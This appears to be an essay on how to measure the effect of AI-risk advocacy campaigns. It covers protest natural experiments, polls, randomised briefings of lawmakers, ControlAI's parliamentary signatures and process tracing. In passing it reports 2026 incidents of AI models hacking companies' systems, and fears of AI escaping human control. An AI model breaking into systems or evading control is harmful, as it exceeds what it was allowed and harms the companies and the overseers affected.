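King, Schneer and White's method also depends on stories that can be delayed. They avoided breaking news and tended to choose quiet weeks. An AI group that releases its film the day after a model hacks a company may have a much larger effect than one that lets a coin toss set the release date, and this method can't measure that difference.

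### Rain on the day of a protest

Researchers can sometimes test a campaign without randomising who receives it. In a natural experiment, they look for something, such as the weather, that changed who received the campaign for reasons unrelated to people's opinions.

Protests are hard to evaluate because the biggest ones happen where people already agree with them. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, the tax filing deadline. The organisers set the date long before anyone knew the forecast, and fewer people go to a rally in the rain. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared places that got at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with places that were equally likely to get it but stayed drier. The data covered 542 counties with rallies, which drew 815 people on average.

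The calculation divides one difference by another:

effect of protesting = difference in votes between dry and rainy places / difference in turnout at the rallies

For instance, suppose dry places had 0.05 percentage points more of their population at the rallies and later gave Republicans an extra 0.95 points of the vote. Each extra 0.1 points of the population at the rallies would then add 1.9 points to the Republican vote. The first two figures are invented, but Madestam and colleagues did find a 1.9-point effect for the 2010 midterm elections. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after larger protests in their districts.

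The calculation assumes that rain affected the later votes only by reducing attendance at the rallies. That is doubtful, because a sunny rally is also more cheerful, gets better pictures in the local paper and gives organisers more chance to meet. Each additional protester seemed to produce far more than one additional vote, which suggests that something besides attendance mattered. Madestam and colleagues argue that even without this assumption, their results show that the first rallies mattered. I trust that broader conclusion more than the exact estimate of votes per protester.

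They also checked whether rainy and dry places would have voted differently regardless of the rally, by repeating the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, when there was no rally. None of those dates gave a cumulative effect as large as the rally date did.

Someone could try the same with the walkout against AI on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms. The rainfall records are free, but they would also need attendance counts from every town that planned an event, including those where hardly anybody came. The Tea Party had more than 500 rallies and at least 440,000 protesters. If the walkout had only a few dozen events and smaller crowds, too few towns would have had rain to learn much. The method would also miss any effect of national television coverage, which reached rainy and dry towns alike.

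### What moved American opinion in 2026

Many people in AI advocacy believe that public concern rose sharply in 2026. The surge in Pause AI's sign-ups suggests that it did, at least among people ready to join a group. National polls are a poor measure of how much it rose among everyone else.

In March, before the summer's disclosures that AI models had broken into real companies' systems, the Ipsos poll found that 66 per cent of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down. In September, after those disclosures, the Associated Press and NORC asked adults about the pace of development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64 per cent answered "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that only half of the 1,502 registered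 voters in another September poll thought AI was moving too fast. That poll was conducted for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against.

These polls asked different questions of different groups, so putting their figures on one graph would wrongly suggest that a summer of hacking incidents left concern unchanged or even reduced it. Agreeing that AI "needs to slow down" is easier than choosing "too fast" from three options, and registered voters aren't the same as all adults. The two September polls differ by about 14 points. Differences of that size could easily hide a real change of five or ten points between spring and autumn.

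Other autumn headlines don't help. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), from mid-September, is about fear of extinction, which is a different subject from the pace of development. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) covered a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October, but a question that mentions Trump also measures what people think of him. Neither result can show a change without an earlier answer to the same question.

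Even polls that ask identical questions need large samples to detect small changes in opinion. If two polls each survey 1,000 people, chance alone can produce a difference of more than four percentage points about one time in twenty.

Suppose, though, that a pollster had asked the same question all year and found a solid rise of eight points. AI models had hacked companies, staff at AI laboratories had warned the public, and company leaders had called for a slowdown, and any of these could have caused the rise. Ortutay and Sanders also mention that data centres were prominent in the midterm campaigns, and they quote a Minnesota truck driver who worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the same weeks, the Future of Life Institute was promoting a call for human control of AI, which Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*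 (2026) covered on 16 September.

One total can't reveal the size of each part:

8 points = incidents + warnings from laboratories + campaigns + jobs + data centres + everything else

The campaigns might have contributed four points of the eight-point rise, or none. They might even have lowered the figure by two points while the incidents raised it by ten. Surveying more people would give a more precise estimate of the total rise, but wouldn't show how much of it came from the campaigns and how much from the incidents.

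The causes also affected one another. A hacking incident makes a campaigner's film more believable, and a campaigner's two years of briefing journalists may be why an incident makes the front page. Nobody can then separate how much each cause contributed, as with the legislator who signed after both a letter and a briefing.

Public support for a campaign's aim is weak evidence that the campaign persuaded people when they give similar support to a different aim. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, which is close to what the Future of Life Institute was asking for. But eight in ten also wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers.

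Dates can at least rule out some causes. The AP-NORC poll took place in September, so neither the October walkout nor MIRI's November film can explain its results. A pollster who had asked the same question every week might have seen a jump after a particular disclosure. Weekly polling works best when events are well separated, but in September 2026 several came within days of each other.

### What staggered advertising could have shown

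A group planning to advertise across the country that summer could have learned much more by randomly choosing which media markets saw the advertisements first. In the invented figures below, news alone raises the share of people who call AI a serious threat from 50 to 62 per cent between July and October, and the advertisements add three points wherever they are running.

| Advertising begins in | July | August | September | October |
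|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 50% | 58% | 63% | 65% |
| September | 50% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| October | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% |

In the markets where the advertisements start in August, concern rises by eight points that month. It also rises by five points in the markets still waiting, because they get the same national news, so the advertisements added three points. An organisation that looked only at the August markets would credit the advertisements with all eight. The same comparison in September also gives an estimate of three points. By October every market has the advertisements, so there are no waiting markets left to compare.

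The design could also show whether advertising has more effect after relevant news. If the gap between markets had been three points in August and six in September, just after a major hacking disclosure, the group would have reason to save money for the weeks after the next such disclosure.

A shift of three percentage points across a whole population is an optimistic target. With 200 interviews per market and an intra-area correlation of 0.01, a simple comparison would need about 65 markets in each group to detect it, out of roughly 210 in the country. Perry's television advertisements cost millions of dollars and had a larger effect, but only while they were running.

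The invented figures are also valid only if the advertisements have no effect outside the markets where they run. In Burkina Faso, one overpowered transmitter contaminated a comparison area, and American media are far less confined to local areas. People may share a striking advertisement from a test market in Ohio on TikTok, and if a senator complains about it, national networks may show it for free. Suppose the advertisement raises concern by four points in the test markets, and national coverage of it raises concern by two points everywhere else. The trial would show an effect of two points, which is half the true effect in the test markets and leaves out the effect on the rest of the country.

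The more a campaign depends on national attention, the more an area trial will underestimate its effect. MIRI's film and the Future of Life Institute's call for human control are meant to get people talking across the country, so they are bad candidates for such a trial. Leaflets, town meetings, local radio and television advertisements that few people share are better suited. Researchers should leave gaps between test and comparison areas, as Glennerster and colleagues did, and ask people in the comparison areas whether they have encountered the campaign.

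For national material, an organisation could borrow King, Schneer and White's method. It controls when it releases its own videos and articles, so it wouldn't have to spend years negotiating with newspapers. It would prepare a video, choose two similar weeks and toss a coin to decide which one gets the release. It could compare how many people wrote to their representatives through its website in each week. This comparison works only if the effect of the release fades before the next week begins. King, Schneer and White needed 35 pairs, which would take an organisation 70 weeks if it ran them one after another.

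## Testing whether lawmakers respond to briefings and to the public

Lawmakers are easier to study than whole populations. Parliaments publish how members vote, which bills they sponsor and what they ask ministers, so an evaluator can follow hundreds of lawmakers without surveying them. An organisation can also choose at random which lawmakers to contact. Political scientists have used these advantages to test link 4, the effect of public pressure or a briefing on a lawmaker's conduct. Some of their experiments changed votes and others had no effect. The one experiment about AI measured only clicks and webinar attendance.

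### Getting lawmakers' attention for AI

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, the researchers Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar about AI. Some messages told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral information and a fact sheet. The control message only described the think tank and linked to its website.

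Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by about 30 per cent over the control message, and neutral information raised it just as much. Messages about social and ethical problems got as much engagement as messages about the economy and competition with China.

The 30 per cent is a relative increase, so if 10 per cent of legislators had responded to the control message, 13 per cent would have responded to a story. Part of the increase may be because the control message had no story or fact sheet to click on. A click shows only that a message reached a legislator's office, where an aide may have opened it, so it isn't evidence that the legislator did anything about AI.

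An AI risk group could repeat this experiment cheaply and follow the legislators for longer. It would send a message about losing control of AI to a random half and a message about jobs to the other half. If about 10 per cent responded, the group could detect a difference of two percentage points between the halves. It could then check which half sponsored more AI bills in the next session.

Daniel Schiff also studied whether public discussion of AI draws politicians' attention to it. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), he compared 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI with the 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress sent between 2017 and 2019. When public tweeting in a given week was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets about AI, 22 per cent above their baseline. When members of Congress tweeted more about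 AI, public tweeting was only 2 per cent higher.

The public may have led Congress, or both may have reacted to the same news. Schiff therefore warns against reading the result as cause and effect. A further analysis used earlier weeks to predict later ones, and public attention again came before attention in Congress. That makes coincidence less likely, but people who follow AI closely enough to use the hashtag probably also hear the news before politicians do.

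Schiff concludes that the public had influence when it discussed innovation but no special influence on ethical questions. The estimates were 20 per cent for innovation and 13 per cent for ethics, and the ethics estimate could be due to chance. But both are too imprecise to show that Congress responded more to one subject than the other. Only 5 per cent of the public's tweets touched on ethics, so the study is a poor guide to how Congress would react to a large public campaign about extinction.

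### Experiments that changed positions

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of shared news because lawmakers in both groups are exposed to the same headlines. Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, has run two on pressure from constituents. The first tested an email lobbying campaign, and Bergan called its effect on legislators "substantial" in a conclusion reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work?* (2009). In the second, he and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would hear from constituents about a specific bill. This contact increased support for the bill by about 12 percentage points, according to the abstract published in Washington Monthly.

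In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015), the effect applies to legislators who received at least one phone call, so constituents did not have to call in large numbers. Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger than 12 points. Still, at least for ordinary legislators, this is better evidence than The Right Questions offered for its claim that those in power ignore public opinion.

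It is less clear that more messages are better. Andrea (2026) reported in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that ControlAI's online tools helped over 30,000 people in the US and UK send more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers in 2025. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that emails have become so easy to generate that legislators can no longer learn much from their number. In its survey of state legislators, a higher volume of messages did not change legislators' responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on obscure ones. Survey answers are weaker evidence than votes, but they give ControlAI a reason to compare the effect of a few personal phone calls with that of many similar emails.

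Legislators may also respond to evidence of what their voters think. In 2008 Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session of the legislature. They gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion.

Policy briefings can also change what legislators do. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports an experiment in a southern state legislature where a staffer for the Veterans Caucus briefed legislators one to one on randomly selected bills. Briefings made legislators about 5 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to cosponsor a bill. When the staffer pointed out a drafting flaw in one bill, the legislators he briefed on it became less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it.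 They were evidently responding to what he told them rather than to the attention.

The briefings persuaded legislators already inclined to support a bill, but not those unlikely to support it. An AI group that briefs only sympathetic lawmakers may therefore see large effects that it would not see in the rest of the legislature.

### Why other experiments found nothing

In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) also offered 2,346 state legislators an online dashboard with data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11 per cent opened it in one experiment and 2.3 per cent in another. Those who opened it were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

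Butler and Nickerson asked voters about the proposals that legislators were about to decide, and gave the legislators the results. Kalla and Porter offered data from a large general survey that legislators had to look up themselves. The first experiment also measured how legislators voted, while the second measured how accurately they judged their constituents' views. A legislator can vote with her district on one bill and still misjudge its views on others. AI groups that commission polls should probably bring each lawmaker a single page on how her own voters see the bill in front of her, rather than send her a link to a national poll.

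*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether it matters who gives the briefing. The researchers returned to the southern legislature and had two people brief randomly chosen members on the same set of veterans' bills. One was again a caucus staffer, and the other was a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once been an intern there. The advocate got access easily, meeting 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him.

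Legislators cosponsored 16.3 per cent of the bills on which nobody had briefed them, 13.5 per cent of those the advocate covered and 26.7 per cent of those the staffer covered. Camp and colleagues' conclusion that legislators trust information from non-partisan staff more than from advocates is plausible, but the raw figures exaggerate the contrast because two already popular bills happened to come up unusually often in the staffer's briefings. After adjusting for this, they estimate the staffer's effect at 4 points, which could easily be chance. Zelizer's earlier experiment is better evidence that staff briefings work. The adjusted estimate for the advocate was −1.2 points, with a margin of error that rules out a gain of more than about 3 points.

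In three further experiments in a northeastern state, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association emailed legislators about higher education funding and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly any did, with or without the lobbyists' information. In two of these experiments, the control group got the same email without the one-page research report. Those two experiments tested whether expertise adds anything to a request, so they can't show whether the request itself had an effect.

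Other research that Camp and colleagues describe also suggests that the messenger and the setting matter. A phone call from an interest group's staffer did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that constituents' calls did. In another experiment, lobbyists raised legislators' public support for a policy by 12 points when they spoke to the legislators' staffers over dinner, but not when they spoke to them in the capitol.

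Timing may also explain some of the null results. Camp and colleagues' lobbyists approached legislators when the bills were largely finished, and they might have had more influence while the bills were still being drafted.

ControlAI's staff resemble the citizen advocate more than the caucus staffer, because they are outsiders who want something. But veterans' benefits are a familiar subject, while Andrea writes that ControlAI often meets lawmakers who have never heard of the risks from superintelligence. Zelizer thinks briefings work by reducing uncertainty. If so, they should have more effect when the subject is new to the lawmaker. The existing experiments don't settle whether a ControlAI briefing changes what a lawmaker does, so ControlAI's own record is worth examining closely.

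### ControlAI's 125 signatures

In December 2024 ControlAI began emailing British lawmakers it had no previous contact with. By 5 May 2026, 125 of them had signed its statement, which calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, written that month by lgonza and a co-author, compares this campaign with eight others in Britain. It ranks ControlAI among the fastest and most efficient, and recommends further funding as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

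lgonza and the co-author disclose an obvious conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied data and commented on a draft. Readers can check the number of signatures, since a public endorsement is of little use to ControlAI if it is secret. They can't check how many lawmakers ControlAI met who then declined to sign. The conflict also matters for the parts that required judgement, such as how demanding each campaign's request was and how new its subject. ControlAI scores high on both, which makes its numbers look more impressive.

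The table below shows recruitment rates, recalculated from lgonza's figures, for the four campaigns that recruited members of parliament fastest. The People's Pledge campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, Zero Hour for a climate and nature bill, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask for the law that became the Climate Change Act.

| Campaign | Lawmakers per year | MPs per year | Lawmakers per year for each member of the parliamentary team |
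|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | about 35 | 31 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 35 | 22–45 |
| Big Ask | 118 | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour and the People's Pledge comes from counting everyone who signed. Of its 125 supporters, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures, such as the Scottish Parliament, and about half of the rest are unelected members of the House of Lords. Among MPs alone, ControlAI recruited at the same rate as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. Its efficiency also falls within the range for Zero Hour, which had one or two people working on Parliament. The Big Ask's supporters made a smaller commitment, because they signed an early day motion, which lets MPs put their names to an opinion.

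Matching Zero Hour is still a good result for ControlAI, which started with no contacts and a subject few politicians had considered. Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters, and Parliament had debated its subject for years.

Two of the other comparisons are of little use because Greenpeace's campaign collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors. The remaining three (the Conservative Environment Network, the Net Zero Scrutiny Group and the international development group Results UK) were building lasting groups of sympathetic politicians or writing open letters, so they were not necessarily aiming for speed.

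lgonza and the co-author chose campaigns that were well known and relatively successful. For recruitment speed, that choice makes the test harder, since ControlAI would presumably look even better against campaigns that failed. But it makes signatures seem more valuable than they are. The Big Ask led to a law and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum, and both are on the list partly because they are famous for it. A fair estimate of how often signatures lead to legislation would also have to include campaigns that collected a hundred names and then disappeared.

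None of these comparisons shows how many lawmakers the briefings persuaded. ControlAI reports that about 48.5 per cent of the lawmakers it briefed who were not already supporters went on to sign. This rate sensibly excludes lawmakers who signed by email or before their meeting began. But lawmakers chose whether to accept a meeting, so the rate can't separate persuasion from prior interest. It would be the same even if half of those who signed would have done so after reading a two-line email.

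ControlAI's figures suggest that many lawmakers signed without a briefing. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings. If each was with one lawmaker who had not yet signed, a signing rate of 48.5 per cent gives about 78 signatures, which leaves 47 of the 125 signatures unexplained. Some meetings may have included several lawmakers, so 47 is a rough figure. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* invites any MP or peer to sign by email.

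lgonza and the co-author admit that they don't know how many signatories would have reached similar views anyway. They nevertheless think ControlAI was clearly the main reason that parliamentarians spoke out, because lawmakers have acknowledged the risk of extinction this strongly only in Britain. That argument has some force. Before the campaign, they found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. But Britain also hosted the 2023 summit at Bletchley, where governments discussed catastrophic risks from AI, so its politicians may have been unusually receptive. And ControlAI wrote the statement, so without ControlAI nobody could have signed it. The briefings may have added much less than the campaign as a whole.

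Results since May are even harder to interpret. By July, Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords and former Labour MP, was leading the campaign, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). So ControlAI no longer depends on outsiders writing to lawmakers they don't know. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in both Britain and the US, amid growing fears that AI systems would escape human control. A lawmaker who signs now may be responding to a briefing, to Berger or to the news.

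### Inviting lawmakers in random order

ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by randomising the order in which it invites lawmakers. It cannot do this properly in Britain, where it has already approached all of them, but Andrea writes that it plans to work in every G7 country. In a new country, it would list 400 lawmakers, invite a random 200 straight away and the other 200 six months later. Just before inviting the second group, it would count the signatures from each group.

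Suppose that 25 per cent of those invited accept a meeting, that 48.5 per cent of those briefed sign, and that 5 per cent of lawmakers sign without a briefing. Only the 48.5 per cent comes from ControlAI's record. The expected difference between the groups is

share accepting × (signing rate after a briefing − signing rate without one) = 0.25 × (0.485 − 0.05) ≈ 11 percentage points

In the group invited first, 50 lawmakers accept and 24 of them sign. Seven or eight of the other 150 also sign, for a total of about 32. In the waiting group, 10 sign. This is an intention-to-treat comparison, so the first group includes the 150 lawmakers who never came to a meeting. With 200 lawmakers in each group, the minimum detectable effect is about 8 percentage points, so the experiment would very probably detect the difference of 11 points.

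The calculation optimistically assumes that lawmakers who accept a meeting are no more inclined to sign than their colleagues. Suppose instead that all 10 lawmakers who would sign anyway are among the 50 who accept. The signing rate among those 50 without a briefing would then be 20 per cent, and the expected difference would fall to 0.25 × (0.485 − 0.20), or about 7 percentage points. The experiment would still have nearly a three in four chance of detecting that difference.

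A low acceptance rate is a more serious threat to the experiment. By lgonza's count, the 125 signatories made up 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, which would mean it met only about 11 per cent of them, though its small team may not have had time to pursue the rest. If only 11 per cent of lawmakers accepted a briefing, the expected difference between the groups would be less than 5 percentage points, and the experiment would need about 460 lawmakers in each group. France's parliament, with 925 members, would be just large enough.

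ControlAI could instead randomise after lawmakers have accepted, as the group in the first section's example did. If 100 of the 400 accept and a random 50 get their meeting first, the comparison includes only lawmakers who agreed to meet. Even if 20 per cent would sign without a briefing, the experiment would have almost a nine in ten chance of detecting the effect. But lawmakers who have agreed to a meeting may lose interest or take offence if they have to wait months for it. A delay of four to six weeks would be easier to explain, and would be long enough if most lawmakers who sign do so soon after their meeting.

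ControlAI's British team averaged about ten meetings a month, so most lawmakers have to wait whatever order it chooses, even if campaigners who expect superintelligence soon may dislike making anyone wait. It can first meet the few lawmakers whose briefings can't be delayed, such as the chair of a committee that is about to consider an AI bill, and exclude them from the analysis. Camp and colleagues left party leaders out of their experiments for this reason.

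Lawmakers also talk to one another. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the New Mexico experiment because legislators who received their districts' results might have passed information to colleagues who didn't. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, found that briefings and cues from close colleagues reinforced each other, so these conversations could be an important part of how briefings work. ControlAI could ask each new signatory who first mentioned the statement to them. If they often name a colleague from the first group, the experiment has underestimated the effect.

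The invitations should be identical and come from the same person. If Berger signed the letters to one group and a junior adviser signed the letters to the other, any difference between the groups might be due to who signed. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman had a political organisation request meetings with 191 congressional offices, and found that offices gave better access to visitors they knew to be campaign donors. ControlAI could test senders separately beforehand, since a higher acceptance rate would make the main experiment more sensitive.

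### Measuring more than the signature

A signature is a convenient outcome to measure, but it is also what ControlAI asks for at the meeting, and lawmakers sometimes endorse things without much thought. Zelizer recalls that in 1971 the Texas House of Representatives unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his work on "population control". The member who proposed the resolution had meant it as a prank on his colleagues.

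ControlAI should therefore also compare what the two groups do without its prompting. Parliamentary records show who asks a minister about superintelligence, raises it in a debate or sponsors a bill. Someone who doesn't know which group each lawmaker was in should read the records and decide which actions count. These actions are rarer than signatures, so the experiment could miss a real effect on them. Even so, if the first group signs far more often than the waiting group but asks no more questions, ControlAI has reason to doubt that the signatures represent much commitment. In Britain, at least some signatories have gone further and backed NC12, an amendment that would give ministers emergency powers to shut down AI systems.

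ControlAI could test the effect of constituents' letters in Britain now. It has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, about a quarter of them in the UK, or roughly 75 per constituency. British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, and lgonza and a co-author estimate that these alone led 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign. Nobody can check that estimate, because ControlAI did not choose at random which parliamentarians would receive the emails.

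To find out, ControlAI would ask subscribers in a random half of constituencies to write to their MPs this month, and ask the rest two months later. About 600 MPs had not signed by May. With 300 of them in each half, and 5 per cent signing without being written to, the experiment could detect an effect of about 6 percentage points, half the size of the effect in Michigan. Bergan has urged citizen groups to run experiments like this, and ControlAI would need little beyond the emails it already sends.

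In a new country, an organisation could randomise briefings and letters together, so that a quarter of lawmakers get an invitation to a briefing, a quarter get letters, a quarter get both and a quarter get neither. With 600 lawmakers, comparing those who get both with those who get neither could detect a combined effect of between 9 and 10 points. Detecting an increase in the persuasive effect of briefings due to letters takes about four times as many lawmakers as detecting an equally large effect of briefings alone, and few parliaments have enough members.

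## Deciding whether a campaign caused a law or decision

For link 5, from lawmakers' conduct to a law or company decision, an evaluator usually has only one case and no comparison group. The evaluator therefore has to ask which explanation best fits the evidence that the decision left behind.

IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* explains that this kind of investigation can show how a cause produced an effect but can't estimate the size of the effect. Without an experiment, an evaluator may become fairly sure that a campaign helped to produce a law but not know whether it raised the law's chances by five percentage points or by fifty.

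### From a plausible story to a test

Contribution analysis, an approach associated with the evaluator John Mayne, starts from a campaign's theory of change and checks whether events followed it. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, describe six steps. The evaluator

1. states the causal question,
2. writes out the theory of change, including its risks and any outside influences,
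3. gathers the evidence that already exists,
4. assembles it into a "contribution story" and looks for weak points,
5. collects new evidence on those weak points, and
6. revises the story.

An evaluator can reasonably conclude that the campaign contributed if its theory of how it would influence the decision was plausible, it did what it planned, the expected steps happened, and the evaluator has accounted for other influences.

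The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a group publishes a report on AI safety testing and meets a minister, who then adds mandatory tests to a bill. Every step in the group's theory happened, but the same steps would have happened if the minister had decided on the tests after an AI model hacked a bank, and met the group only out of courtesy. An evaluator using contribution analysis would have to consider the hack, but the method doesn't specify what evidence to look for or how to judge its strength. Befani and Mayne therefore combine it with process tracing, a method that political scientists use to explain single events.

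Process tracing begins with a claim narrow enough that it could turn out to be wrong, such as "the minister added clause 9 in May because her officials had read our report". "Our campaign put AI safety on the agenda" is too vague because it fits almost any course of events. The Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015) recommends breaking the claim into as few parts as possible without skipping a step, with each part stating who did what. In the clause 9 example, an official read the report, recommended testing to the minister and drafted the clause, and the minister approved it.

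The evaluator then lists rival explanations. The minister may have already planned the tests, reacted to the bank hack, copied another country's law or given in to her own backbenchers. Before looking at the evidence, the evaluator writes down what they would expect to find in documents, interviews and the order of events if each explanation were true. If the minister was reacting to the hack, for example, the first draft of the clause should date from after it. Writing this down beforehand makes it harder to treat whatever turns up as support for the campaign.

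The evaluator has to investigate rival explanations as thoroughly as the campaign. Befani and Mayne give an invented example in which girls' test scores rise after their teachers attend a course on girls' needs. Another possible explanation is that a local garment factory closed, which gave girls more time to study. The evaluator can drop that explanation if no factory closed, or if the girls who lost their jobs spent the time on housework instead, but interviewing only the teachers would not reveal this.

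### Four tests and one calculation

How much a piece of evidence should change an evaluator's mind depends on how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Process tracers distinguish four tests on this basis.

- A straw in the wind is about as likely either way. The minister met the group, but ministers meet many groups.
- A hoop test looks for something that is very likely if the claim is true but may well turn up if it is false. Officials must have had the report before they drafted the clause. If they didn't, the claim is almost certainly wrong, but having it doesn't show that they used it.
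- A smoking gun is very unlikely if the claim is false, though it may be missing even if the claim is true. An example is an internal note that gives the report as the reason for the clause.
- A doubly decisive test looks for something that is very likely if the claim is true and very unlikely if it is false. A complete file of drafts and emails might provide one, but campaigners rarely get to see such a file.

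Bayes' theorem turns these judgements into a calculation:

confidence after = (prior × likelihood if true) / (prior × likelihood if true + (1 − prior) × likelihood if false)

The prior is the evaluator's confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence. Suppose it is 0.30. The evaluator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of finding the internal note if the claim is true, since officials often don't write down their reasons. If the claim is false, the chance is 5 per cent, because an official might cite a report to justify a decision already made. If the note turns up,

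confidence after = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.77

If it is not found, confidence falls only to 0.21. The table shows this calculation for all four tests, using invented likelihoods and the same prior of 0.30.

| Test | Likelihood if true | Likelihood if false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 45% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
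| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 40% | 5% | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.02 |

A confidence of 0.77 means there is a 77 per cent chance that the claim is true, not that the campaign deserves 77 per cent of the credit. The claim may be only that the report was one of several necessary causes of the clause. Similarly, Befani and Mayne point out that a smoking gun can confirm that one cause played a part without ruling out others.

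An evaluator can repeat the calculation for each new piece of evidence, using the last result as the next prior, but only if the pieces are independent. A second internal note with the same likelihoods would raise confidence from 0.77 to 0.96, but it should barely change the figure if its writer had copied the first note.

### Are the probabilities invented?

The 5 per cent is a guess, because nobody has counted how often officials cite reports that didn't influence them. The prior and the 40 per cent are guesses too. If the evaluator raised the 5 per cent to 20 per cent, confidence in the claim after finding the note would fall from 0.77 to 0.46. A campaign could therefore choose numbers that produce a favourable verdict.

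Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, suggests that evaluators can describe their confidence in words such as "highly confident" or "barely more confident than not", and a specialist can then convert each phrase into a range of probabilities. Evaluators then don't have to choose between 0.72 and 0.77, but the ranges are still a matter of judgement.

Evaluators who avoid numbers still guess at probabilities but don't show their guesses. Anyone who calls an official's note "strong evidence" is assuming that the note would be unlikely if the campaign had made no difference. If they write that probability as 5 per cent, a critic can argue that it should be 20 and everyone can see how the conclusion changes. The formula also helps to prevent mistakes. Befani found that people in her workshops tended to confuse hoop tests with smoking guns. A campaign that did this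 would treat sending a minister its report as proof that it had persuaded her.

An evaluator should ask people outside the campaign to set the likelihoods before anyone looks for the evidence, and should do the calculation only for the few most important pieces. The evaluator should report the result as a range, because the second decimal place is not meaningful. If the chance of finding the note if the claim is false could be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent, the probability that the claim is true is between 0.46 and 0.90. A funder can reasonably conclude that the report may well have mattered, but that the case is far from settled.

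### The health campaign in Ghana

In January 2013 Oxfam used process tracing to evaluate the Universal Health Care Campaign, a coalition of Ghanaian civil society groups. The coalition wanted free health care for everyone and argued that the country's health insurance scheme was a poor way to pay for it. The Centre for Development Impact later used two of the evaluation's claims to illustrate the tests.

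One claim was that the campaign had made its member groups better at planning and working together. Two pieces of evidence were straws in the wind: members had attended a presentation of the campaign's report on the insurance scheme, where they could question its authors, and advocacy for free health care increased considerably after the report came out. The claim also passed a hoop test, because there had been little coordinated advocacy before the report, which ruled out the rival explanation that the groups were already working together. The Centre for Development Impact concluded that the evidence gave "reasonable confidence" in the claim.

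The other claim was that pressure from the campaign had led the National Health Insurance Authority to change how it calculated the scheme's active membership. The evaluation had strong direct evidence for this. Ghana's delegation to an international meeting in Geneva called the report "very helpful" and said it had "prompted us to revise our figures". The authority had originally dismissed the report, so the admission was awkward. The Centre for Development Impact had high confidence in this claim, but warned that evaluators rarely find such a clear link between a campaign and a policy change.

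The quotation is good evidence, though a delegation at a meeting on universal health care may have wanted to seem open to criticism. It also supports only a modest claim, since revising a membership figure is a much smaller change than making health care free for everyone. A campaign could easily quote the delegation in a way that obscured the difference.

The Centre for Development Impact also sorted the evidence into tests after the evaluation, so nobody had committed in advance to what would count against the campaign. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017) later used the Ghana evaluation to demonstrate the Bayesian version of the method in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*. They argue that this version reduces the tendency to look only for confirmation.

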